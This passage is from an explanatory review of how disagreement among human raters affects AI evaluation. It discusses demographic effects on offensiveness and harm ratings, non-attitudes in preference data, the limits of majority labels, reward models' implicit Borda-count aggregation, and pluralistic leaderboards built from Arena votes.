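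These results don't rule out real group differences that the model failed to learn. It learned from only 183 raters for offensiveness and 86 for safety, which is few for detecting small differences between many groups. The scoring method can also hide a difference. If 36% of one group and 26% of another find a comment offensive, "not offensive" is the best single guess for both groups, so knowing the group doesn't change the prediction. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite a study with the opposite result, *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023), in which demographics improved predictions of individual ratings and identification numbers made them worse.

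### How much is left to the individual?

Newer research measures a wider range of personal characteristics. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts to an AI system from 0 to 100. The researchers selected these from more than 60,000 prompts they had generated, concentrating on borderline cases, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm. They recorded ten demographic characteristics of each rater and 21 psychological measures, covering values, moral concerns, empathy and familiarity with AI.

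Together, these characteristics explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings. Allowing them to interact, so that education could matter more for people with some personalities than for others, raised this to 6.9%. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved crime or harm to children, explained 27.3%. People who had experienced more abuse online gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Race, income, religion and sexual orientation did not predict ratings on their own.

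Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation comes from the prompts, which limits what personal traits can explain. A model that uses only traits is also limited because it can show whether some people give higher ratings in general, but not whether they are stricter about one subject and more lenient about another. Conservatives gave higher ratings overall in Li and colleagues' study, but those in Sap and colleagues' study gave lower ratings to prejudiced posts. When Li and colleagues allowed the effect of a trait to vary with the prompt, they found many interactions between traits and prompts, but each was small.

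A person's previous ratings were more useful. With no examples, GPT-4.1 predicted ratings of 50 new prompts with an average error of about 26 points. Showing it the group's average ratings of the other 100 prompts reduced the error to 25 points, and showing it the person's own ratings reduced it to 20. A person's own ratings also show how they use the scale, so the improvement doesn't come only from learning their attitudes. Some of the remaining error is probably due to people answering inconsistently.

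Cultural differences also explain much less of the variation in offensiveness ratings than differences between individuals do. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries, most of whom rated 35 English social media comments for offensiveness. On a scale from 0 to 4, average ratings ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the region around China to 1.19 in Arab countries. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. Yet differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions.

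The individual share reflects general strictness and how people use the rating scale, as well as moral disagreement. Davani and colleagues found that people who cared more about protecting others from harm gave higher ratings, but each point above their country's average on a five-point measure of this concern went with an increase of only 0.14. Everyone in the study was fluent in English, so it may understate cultural differences among people who speak only their local language.

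### Choosing raters

Background thus explains modest differences in average ratings, and its effect depends on the subject matter. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement between raters, Xu and Jurgens (2026) similarly report that gender, race, age and politics influence judgements of hate speech and other socially sensitive content, but don't consistently explain differences in tasks such as judging word similarity. Most of the lasting variation is between people who share a background. Specific beliefs explain some of it, especially beliefs about the item's subject.

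Small group differences can still change the outcome of an evaluation, because averaging removes much of the variation between individuals. In the earlier example, suppose an evaluator calls the comment offensive if its average rating is above 50. A single rater would rate it above 50 about 60% of the time if drawn from the first group and about 40% if drawn from the second. With panels of 50 raters, the average would be above 50 for 96% of panels from the first group and 4% from the second. The choice of group matters most for borderline items like this one.

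Rastogi and colleagues simulated such panels by repeatedly drawing five raters from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 bias-related images, South Asian, Latin American and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that other raters would probably have passed as safe. Chance may explain some of these cases. Each image had only about six raters from each ethnic group, so the repeated draws mostly selected the same people.

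An evaluator who wants to know what a population finds offensive should recruit raters who resemble that population. If the content concerns a particular group, the evaluator needs enough raters from that group to estimate their views separately, because other raters can outvote them when labels are decided by majority. Group members also sometimes know more than outsiders. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which community members interpreted gang-related language differently from academic annotators. One rater per group isn't enough, because that person's views may be far from the group's average.

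An evaluator needs some of a person's own labels to predict that person's judgements. Xu and Jurgens find that the most successful models use partial pooling, which draws on other raters' labels to help estimate each individual's judgements. A model can start from what similar people say and rely more on the rater's own answers as they accumulate. They also warn that pooling people by demographic group can hide differences within each group and reinforce stereotypes.

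Giving an AI model a demographic profile is a poor substitute for recruiting raters from that group. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) gave 23 models profiles such as "woman" or "Black" and compared their predictions with real ratings from each group. The profiles tended to move predictions closer to the ratings of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness.

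In one example, four men and four women rated a comment criticising laws about women's bodies. The two groups had the same average rating, but the men used only two neighbouring ratings, while the women's ratings ranged from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive". When the researchers asked a Llama model to answer as a woman, it assigned an 84% probability to "not offensive at all", though only two of the four women had given that answer.

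## What if a rater has no settled attitude or preference?

A labelling form collects an answer from every rater, including those who have never thought about the question. If many raters have no view, researchers can't learn about people's values from the disagreement between them, and an evaluation that preserves this disagreement preserves noise. Survey researchers encountered this problem decades before anyone labelled data for AI systems.

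### Answers without opinions

American researchers asked the same people the same questions about public policy in 1956, 1958 and 1960. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) found that people's answers to a question were only weakly correlated from one interview to the next. Converse concluded that many people had no opinion on the issue but chose an answer more or less at random to oblige the interviewer. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes.

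The timing of the changes in people's answers suggests that they were not simply changing their minds. If opinions drift at a steady rate and answers given two years apart have a correlation of 0.4, the correlation over four years should be 0.4², or 0.16. In the real interviews, the correlations over two years were almost as low as those over four. This fits a population in which some people have fixed views and the rest answer at random. If 40% have fixed views, for example, the correlation is 0.4 over any interval.

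Imprecise questions would produce the same pattern even if everyone had a stable opinion, because vague wording or ill-fitting answer options can add error each time someone answers. If stable opinions account for 40% of the variation in answers, the correlation between answers from two interviews is again 0.4, however far apart they are. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (1974) reanalysed the same interviews with a model in which answers can vary around a true attitude, and rejected the claim that only 20 to 30% of Americans had true attitudes on policy.

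Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) developed this reply in *The Strength of Issues*. They averaged people's answers to many questions on one broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy, so that errors on separate questions partly cancelled out. The averages became more stable as more questions were added, and could approach the stability of people's attachment to a political party. By the Spearman-Brown formula, if single answers correlate at 0.4, averages of ten answers should correlate at 0.87.

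A high correlation between averages doesn't prove that everyone has a view. Suppose 40% of people have a fixed leaning that decides all ten of their answers, and 60% answer at random. The averages again correlate at 0.87, because the random answerers' averages bunch near the middle and have little effect on the correlation. Researchers also have to check whether the averages are stable for nearly everyone or only for some people.

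Averaging also changes what the researchers measure. A stable average shows that someone leans a certain way on economic policy, but not that they have a settled view on any one proposal. Similarly, a rater may be reliably strict about insults but have no settled view of a particular comment. An evaluation with one label per comment depends on judgements of individual comments, so this reply is a weaker defence of it.

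### Opinions formed while answering

The political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that people hold many considerations about an issue, some of them conflicting, and that their answer depends on which ones come to mind. This account lies between fixed opinions and random answers. Suppose a rater has ten considerations about a joke, and seven of them make it seem offensive. If only one comes to mind, the rater will say "offensive" 70% of the time, and two of their answers will match 58% of the time. If five come to mind and the rater follows the majority, they will say "offensive" 92% of the time, and two of their answers will match 85% of the time.

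The rater has the same considerations in both cases but looks more settled after thinking of more of them. On this account, the mix of considerations can be stable even when the answers aren't, so a researcher who discarded this rater's answers as random would lose a real leaning towards "offensive".

Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it, so the way of asking can change the result. He and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this with gambles in 1971. For example, someone may choose a 90% chance of winning $4 over a 10% chance of winning $40, but put a higher price on the second bet. This is called a preference reversal. One explanation is that people attend more to the odds when they choose and more to the prize when they name a price.

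A retest can miss a constructed preference of this kind. Someone might choose the first bet every time and give the second a higher price every time, so the answers to each question would look reliable. Similarly, raters might choose a short AI response in a direct comparison but give a longer one a higher score when they rate the two separately. MultiPref, which uses direct comparisons, and HelpSteer2, which uses separate scores, might therefore record different preferences even if the same people had rated the same responses.

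### Four types of response in AI preference data

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to the human judgements that developers use to train AI models. They argue that researchers should find out whether an answer expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with other people's answers. They divide answers into four types and recommend a different treatment for each.

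| Type | What happens | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | Exclude the answer or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a preference from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misreads the task or isn't paying attention | Correct the task or screen raters |
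| Genuine preference | The answer reflects the rater's values or tastes, even if these aren't fully settled | Use the answer and represent differences between people |

The types don't have sharp boundaries, and Ghafouri and colleagues present them as a range from no information about values to a strong signal. They accept that many comparisons probably reflect stable preferences, particularly those between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one.

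They searched PRISM and PluriHarms for similar items that the same person had rated, to see how often people contradict themselves. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

Both totals include differences that aren't contradictions. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had exactly the same prompt and response. In nearly all the others, the prompt was the same but the response wasn't, so a different score may have been justified. An appendix reports much higher figures for PRISM, with 43,933 similar pairs of which 55% were inconsistent, but doesn't explain the difference. That rate is about the same for loosely similar prompts as for identical ones. Participants rated up to four responses to each prompt, so many of these pairs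 may be ratings of different answers to the same question.

The 673 pairs of ratings in PluriHarms come from seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judge one prompt more harmful than the other in four of the seven. For example, they consider it more invasive to ask about the personal details a school keeps on its pupils than to ask how it records grades. In 106 cases, a rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as expected. The paper's later analysis treats these ratings as consistent, but the paper also counts them among the 240 inconsistent ones.

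The other three pairs provide better evidence, because both prompts in each pair make essentially the same request. A person's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. Differences this large occurred in 24% of ratings for the reactor pair and 22% for a pair about software security, but only 5% for a harmless pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. Raters who weren't paying attention should have contradicted themselves on all three pairs, so inattention probably explains only a small part of the inconsistency. But one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and raters scored the first reactor prompt 15 points higher on average, so some may have thought it was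 more dangerous.

### The 44 repeated ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in PRISM where the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to an identical prompt and response from the same model. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

One participant wrote "Hello" and the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The participant rated this reply 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues could think of no preference that would explain all three scores, so they classified them as non-attitudes. Another participant gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified this as a constructed preference, because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. A measurement artefact occurred when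 a model only repeated the user's question and received scores of 47 and 1.

Ghafouri and colleagues selected only inconsistent ratings, so, as they acknowledge, these percentages can't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. They also had to infer what raters were thinking, partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and other pleasantries as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight factual questions, but none of the 18 remaining cases. This pattern largely follows from how they assigned the categories, although they treat it as support for them.

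The pattern also weakens the link to their main concern, judgements about values. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and they classified three of these as constructed preferences and one as genuine. The study therefore provides examples of people with no preference about a greeting, but none of people with no attitude on a moral or political question.

Some of the repeated ratings may come from the same occasion. After the opening message, PRISM showed participants two responses from the same model side by side. One participant wrote "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice" and scored two identical replies 100 and 50. People rarely send such a message twice, so the two replies may have appeared together. If so, the different scores would suggest carelessness or confusion about the slider more than a change of mind.

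Kirk and colleagues had already looked at identical responses in PRISM without selecting for inconsistency. They found 44 cases in which a participant had rated the same text more than once, usually because two models gave the same answer to one prompt. The scores differed by a median of 1 point and an average of 5.8. One participant gave three identical greetings 97, 93 and 97. When different people rated an identical response, the gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged 35.4 points. Ratings made side by side mainly show how precisely people can place a slider, so they don't prove that anyone's opinion lasts. But they suggest that scores as far apart as 10, 50 and 100 are exceptional.

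### Does filtering remove noise or a point of view?

The paper's most consequential result concerns whether prompts in PluriHarms count as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{expected variance in random sets of the rater's scores}}$$

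A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across randomly chosen prompts. Raters with lower ratios tended to give higher harm scores (correlation −0.65). The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the overall judgement more permissive rather than adding neutral noise.

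This ratio doesn't measure whether people repeat their answers, because nobody rated the same prompt twice. Li and colleagues wrote the prompts to range from benign to harmful. A rater who gives every prompt about self-harm a 90 will therefore look more consistent than one who scores a request to understand the risks differently from a request for methods. The ratio also varied over four times as much between themes as between raters, as one would expect if it depended partly on the mix of prompts in each theme.

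Strict raters may also have lower ratios because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. Dividing by the rater's own variance only partly corrects for this. Suppose two raters score every prompt either 90 or 10 and would always repeat their answers. If a rater gives 90 to a proportion $p$ of prompts, the variance of that rater's scores is $6400\,p(1-p)$.

| Rater | All prompts scored 90 | Prompts in one theme scored 90 | Inconsistency ratio |
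|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 95% | 0.30 |
| Lenient | 20% | 50% | 1.56 |

These raters differ only in how serious a request must be before they call it harmful, but the lenient one looks five times as inconsistent. The example assumes that prompts within a theme are more harmful than average. This is likely in PluriHarms, because its themes are types of harm, and harmless prompts that fit no theme still count towards the random sets. Ghafouri and colleagues don't test whether strictness or the end of the scale explains their correlation.

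They report that removing the less consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. That figure apparently combines two results from a simulation in their appendix, which repeatedly drew five raters for each of 150 prompts and called a prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, or 11.3%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11, which brings the total to 28, or 18.7%.

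Even that figure is hard to interpret, because many prompts are borderline and removing half the raters at random would probably change some verdicts too. If the ratio partly measures leniency, filtering by it would remove lenient raters' views along with any noise. The remaining raters would agree more, but partly because filtering had excluded those who disagreed with them. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

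### Consistent answers to different questions

Raters can also disagree because they understand a criterion differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. They call this measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people. As with ambiguous instructions, a retest can't detect the problem if each person applies their own meaning consistently.

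Researchers can ask raters how they understood the question, and can also test for differential item functioning, which occurs when groups with the same overall level of the trait being measured respond differently to particular items. For example, two groups might find AI responses equally helpful on average, but one might give higher scores to reassuring answers and the other to detailed ones.

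A test like this reveals the difference between the groups but can't show whether they misunderstood each other's criterion or valued different things. In Narimanzadeh and colleagues' model, people who weigh an item's features differently really perceive it differently, but Ghafouri and colleagues would treat some of the same differences as a fault in the question. If a developer wants to know which answer people would rather receive, a preference for reassurance is part of the result. A developer who wants to know which answer is more informative should ask raters that explicitly.

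Interviews for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* show how raters can read extra meanings into a criterion. Raters scored 1,000 texts from 0 for fully objective to 100 for fully subjective. One rater looked first at a text's adjectives and then at its purpose, and gave a higher score to a text meant to sell something even if its language was neutral. About a third of the texts were advertisements, so a rater who considered only the wording could have scored many of them differently. A rater also wondered whether the statement that all humans have a right to clean drinking water is objective or subjective.

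The order of the texts may have mattered too. One of the two raters who repeated part of the task four months later said that, after several subjective texts in a row, they might have started looking for signs of objectivity and given the next text a lower score. Each rater saw the texts in a different random order, so this could create disagreement between people with the same standards. Showing everyone the same order could instead push all their scores in the same direction and create false agreement.

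In that second round, the two raters agreed with each other more than with their own earlier scores. A fourth rater's scores correlated with their second-round scores at only 0.420 and 0.403, much lower than the correlation between the two raters. The pair may therefore have moved towards an understanding of the scale that the fourth rater didn't share.

Asking people how sure they are may not identify the doubtful answers. The Estonian raters rated how certain they were about each text, but their certainty barely correlated with how much they disagreed (−0.09). The fourth rater marked 392 texts "not at all certain" and still agreed with the others about as well as they agreed among themselves across the full dataset.

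### Which differences are genuine?

If raters answered at random, the differences between them wouldn't last. In the study of abstract paintings, women agreed with their own ratings from a week earlier far more than with one another, so most of them must have had real preferences. Judgements of harm also show a personal pattern that purely random answers couldn't have produced. All 13 language models that Li and colleagues tested this way predicted a person's new ratings better from that person's own ratings than from group averages.

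The claim that raters genuinely disagree is much weaker when each rater has judged each item only once, especially if their preferences are slight. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called a response "much better" preferred it again three days later 73.9% of the time. For "slightly better", the figure was 58.6%, compared with the 50% expected from choosing between the two responses at random. The 58.6% figure comes from only about 29 comparisons, but it gives little reason to treat a split over slight preferences as a conflict of values.

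Developers can check fairly cheaply whether their own raters answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the first showing and the repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is too few to judge individuals precisely. A rater whose answers would match 75% of the time in the long run could easily match on anywhere from 55% to 90% of 20 repeats. The repeats are more useful when combined across raters to show which kinds of question people answer consistently.

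## What does a majority label hide in an evaluation?

An evaluation that keeps only the majority label discards disagreement between raters before scoring, even when a developer has checked that each rater answers consistently. Three small calculations show how this changes what a score means.

### Three calculations

Suppose people split 60 to 40 over whether each comment in a test is offensive, with the majority choosing "offensive" for some comments and "not offensive" for others. A system that always gives the majority label scores 100%, but it agrees with a randomly chosen person only 60% of the time. A typical person who took the same test would also score 60%. The system scores higher because the test counts every minority reaction as an error, so the gap is not evidence that the system judges offensiveness better than people do.

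If the comments had correct labels and each person found them 60% of the time, the same figures would mean that the system really was better than people. The claim therefore depends on the comments having correct labels, and the score can't show whether they do.

Suppose a test has 50 comments that split people 95 to 5 and 50 that split them 55 to 45. A system loses one point for giving the minority's label on either kind, but doing so lowers the share of people who agree with it from 95% to 5% on the first kind and only from 55% to 45% on the second.

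| System | Comments given the minority's label | Score against majority labels | Average share of people who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 that split 95 to 5 | 90% | 66% |
| B | 10 that split 55 to 45 | 90% | 74% |
| C | 30 that split 55 to 45 | 70% | 72% |

A and B have the same score, but people agree with B more often. They also agree with C more often than with A, even though C scores 20 points lower.

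Finally, suppose that three of every ten raters belong to a group that always gives the opposite answer to the other seven. The group loses every vote by seven to three. Replacing its members with people who agreed with the majority would not change any label or any system's score. A system that suited the group perfectly would score 0%. With random panels of five, the group would hold a majority about 16% of the time, but a developer who kept only the labels couldn't distinguish the labels the group decided from careless errors.

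### Scoring classifiers against individual people

By 2021, programs that detect toxic comments scored very well on standard tests, but critics kept finding obvious mistakes. Gordon and colleagues re-scored such programs against individual raters' labels instead of majority labels. They estimated each rater's usual answer, or primary label, to discount momentary slips.

If a single answer to a yes/no question differs from the primary label with probability $p$, raters who are asked twice contradict themselves at the rate

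$$r = 2p(1-p)$$

People waver more on contested comments, so Gordon and colleagues calculated this separately for comments with different levels of disagreement. Their largest dataset came from Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse. On comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives $p$ = 0.176. They then corrected the observed share of each answer, $q$, to estimate the share of primary labels:

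$$q^* = \frac{q - p}{1 - 2p}$$

A split of 60 to 40 becomes about 65 to 35. The last step was to draw several labels for each comment in these proportions and score the program against all of them.

They applied this method to an imaginary system that always gives the majority label, and so would get a perfect score on a standard test. The toxicity figures are AUROC, which here measures how well the system ranks "toxic" judgements above "not toxic" ones, and the other figures are accuracy.

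| Task | Score against raters' raw answers | Score against estimated primary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of articles | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in pictures | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Meaning of a word in context | 98.7% | 99.7% |

They also re-scored a real toxicity classifier, and its AUROC fell from 0.973 to 0.726. Its recall, the share of "toxic" labels it matched, fell from 0.827 to 0.499. Its precision, the share of its "toxic" predictions that matched the labels, fell only slightly, from 0.527 to 0.514.

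The imaginary system's recall was 0.494, so even after the correction for noise, about half of the "toxic" judgements were about comments that most raters had judged non-toxic. A test against majority labels counts a system as correct when it ignores all of those judgements.

Gordon and colleagues describe the imaginary system's scores as the highest any classifier could reach. This is true of accuracy but not of recall, which would be 100% for a classifier that flagged every comment. A system that ranked comments by how many people found them toxic could also have a higher AUROC.

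The size of the drop is uncertain too. Some raters had judged the same comment at least three times, so Gordon and colleagues could compare their estimates with those raters' usual answers. The correction closed only 27% of the gap in accuracy and 36% of the gap in AUROC, so the adjusted scores probably still include some noise and are too low. Another method of estimating noise, meant for datasets without repeated questions, gave the imaginary system a toxicity score of 0.806 instead of 0.734.

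### Scoring agreed and contested questions separately

A simpler approach is to keep majority labels for questions on which raters agree and use the spread of answers for the rest. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tried this with six multimodal models, which process text and video. Raters had answered five yes/no questions about 300 TikTok posts related to a 2024 state election in Saxony. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was above 0.667 for whether a post was political (0.81) and whether it concerned Saxony (0.74), but below it for whether a post was meant to entertain (0.55), was intolerant (0.48) or encouraged reflection (0.38).

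For the two questions that raters agreed on, Ruiz and colleagues calculated F1, which combines precision and recall, against the majority label. For the other three, they ran each model five times and used the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the share of raters who said yes and the share of runs in which the model said yes, averaged over posts, so lower is better. They also used a second measure of the distance between the raters' answers and the model's. Model sizes are given in billions of parameters (B).

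| Model | Political (F1) | Saxony (F1) | Entertaining (Brier) | Intolerant (Brier) | Reflective (Brier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 3B | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

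Ruiz and colleagues conclude that larger models excel when people agree, while medium-sized models often capture disagreement better. In their results, this pattern is clear only for the Qwen models on intolerance. The medium-sized Gemma model also did at least as well as the largest one on questions where people agreed, and the largest Qwen model was the best Qwen model on the other two contested questions.

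A model that answered yes in half of its runs on every post would have a Brier score of at most 0.25, because its rate of yes answers would always be within 0.5 of the share of raters who answered yes. All six models did worse than this baseline on whether posts were meant to entertain.

The division into agreed and contested questions is also coarse. A post that every rater found intolerant counts as contested, while a post whose raters disagreed about whether it was political gets a single label. Dividing the posts by how much their raters agreed would avoid this, if each post had enough raters.

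### How preference training combines divided opinions

Reward models can fail to capture disagreement even when developers train them on every rater's answer. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who the rater is. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard training with the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by a voting rule called Borda count.

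Apart from a constant that doesn't affect the order, an option's Borda count is its average win rate against the other options:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

Here $n$ is the number of options and $p(a,b)$ is the share of choices between $a$ and $b$ that favour $a$. The theorem follows from a property of the Bradley-Terry scores, $r$. At the best fit, each option's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual win rates:

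$$\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}} = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

Raising an option's score raises its predicted total. An option with a higher actual total must therefore have a higher score.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which Borda count and the majority choose differently. Five people rank three colours:

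| | Two people | Three people |
|---|---|---|
| First | Red | Blue |
| Second | Green | Red |
| Third | Blue | Green |

Three of the five like blue best, so blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, and its average win rate is 60%. Red loses to blue but beats green by five votes to zero, so its average is (40% + 100%) / 2 = 70%. Red therefore wins the Borda count. In the traditional version of the rule, a first place earns two points and a second place one, which gives red 7 points, blue 6 and green 2.

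Without green, blue would win by three votes to two, so adding an option that nobody ranks first reverses the order of the other two. Voters can also gain by misstating their preferences. If the three people who like blue best pretended to like red least, blue would win with 6 points to green's 5 and red's 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters could influence a reward model this way.

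Red isn't obviously the wrong answer, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this research, describes Borda count as favouring compromises that no group strongly opposes over responses that polarise people. But a developer who uses standard preference training adopts Borda count, whether or not they meant to.

Keeping only majority labels changes the rule for combining votes. If the developer replaces the five votes on each pair of colours with the majority label, blue wins both comparisons, red wins one and green wins none. A reward model trained on these labels will rank blue first. Similarly, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that standard training respects the majority when a single person labels each pair, although each majority then consists of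 one person.

The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that all pairs are compared equally often, and that the model can give each option any score. Real reward models learn from limited data and have to generalise to new prompts, so they may only approximate Borda count.

Neither majority voting nor Borda count reflects how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students about college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention them less. If mentioning the grants leaves each of 80 richer students one unit worse off and each of 20 poorer students ten units better off, the net gain is 120 units, but a vote would go 80 to 20 against mentioning them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit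 from comparisons alone.

They also prove that the learned ranking matches the average benefit if hidden context changes each option's value by a random amount that is independent of the other options and follows the same distribution. Ordinary momentary noise may meet this condition. The college example does not, because the value of grant information varies much more between students than the value of most other advice. Whether training produces the right ranking can therefore depend on whether disagreement is noise or lasting variation.

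In one experiment, some raters chose the more helpful of two responses and others chose the less harmful one. The hidden context was which of these questions a rater had answered. The researchers trained a standard reward model on both sets of choices and tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The model gave the harmful response the higher score 25.1% of the time. A model trained only on the harmlessness data did so 3.7% of the time, but was no better than chance at identifying helpful responses. The researchers also trained a distributional reward model, which predicts a distribution of scores for each response, and ranked responses by the low end of that distribution. This lowered the rate on jailbreaks from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

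### Can one leaderboard represent different users?

Public leaderboards often use the same Bradley-Terry model to rank AI systems. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), users see two anonymous responses to their prompt and vote on which is better. Arena combines everyone's votes into one ranking.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows that different populations can produce identical votes. In one population, 60% of users rank six models in the order A, B, C, D, E, F, and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. In the second, people's rankings are more mixed and everyone's favourite is A, B or C. For every pair of models, the votes split the same way in both populations, so the leaderboard order is A, B, C, D, E, F for both. In the second population, every user who tries the top three models will find their favourite, but in the first,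 40% of users will find only the three they like least.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose local stability as a test for this failure. A list of the top $k$ models fails if more than $1/k$ of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. In the first population, 40% of users prefer F to all of A, B and C, which is more than a third, so the top three fail. Replacing C with F would fix this.

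A different voting rule isn't enough if it uses only the vote totals for each pair. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries, which choose between options at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative would be expected to win a majority vote against the result. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) applies them to comparing AI models. But when one option beats all the others, as A does here by 60 to 40, a maximal lottery always chooses it, so the 40% would get their least favourite model every time.

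Haghtalab and colleagues instead ask each user for several comparisons, which reveals whether the same people are repeatedly outvoted. They tested this method in a simulation based on Arena data, with 20 models and a cluster of users for each of 20 types of prompt. Their rankings passed at every list length. The standard ranking failed only for the top four and top five when users within a cluster had very similar preferences, only for the top five when preferences varied more, and not at all when they varied most. The simulation assumes that users never contradict themselves. The method's mathematical guarantee is weak, because it allows at least $16/k$ of users to be dissatisfied with a list of $k$ models, so it rules out nothing for lists of 16 models or fewer.

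In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models. They report that 72% of the votes cancel out, because each is matched by a vote for the other model in the same pair. The less popular model in each pair therefore won 36% of votes on average. This split could reflect varied preferences, but it would also occur if everyone had identical tastes and each model answered some prompts better than others.

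Moondra and colleagues found much stronger patterns when they grouped votes by language. Grok 4, for example, came third overall but last among users writing in Afro-Asiatic languages such as Arabic and Hausa. But a model may write worse in some languages, so this doesn't show that speakers of different languages want different things. Some groups also had as few as 50 votes to rank up to 52 models, which can produce extreme results by chance.

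Moondra and colleagues also report that five rankings together account for over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. They count a vote as accounted for if at least one of the five gives the winning model a high enough probability. Two opposite rankings with large gaps between models would together pass this test for nearly every vote, even if people had voted at random. The 96% figure therefore isn't evidence that users fall into five groups. The researchers acknowledge that the data don't identify voters, so they can't separate differences between users from one user's inconsistency.

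An older Arena dataset does identify individual users. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used it to calculate separate rankings for 115 users who had each voted at least 25 times. The personal rankings had an average correlation with the overall ranking of 0.43 using Elo ratings, but only 0.04 using the Bradley-Terry model. Both figures came from the same votes, so much of the apparent disagreement depends on the calculation. Users submitted an average of 59 prompts each, while the 20 models form 190 possible pairs. With so few votes, even people with identical preferences would get noticeably different rankings. Gârbacea and colleagues tested whether the correlations differed from zero, but not whether they were lower than they would be if users shared the same preferences.

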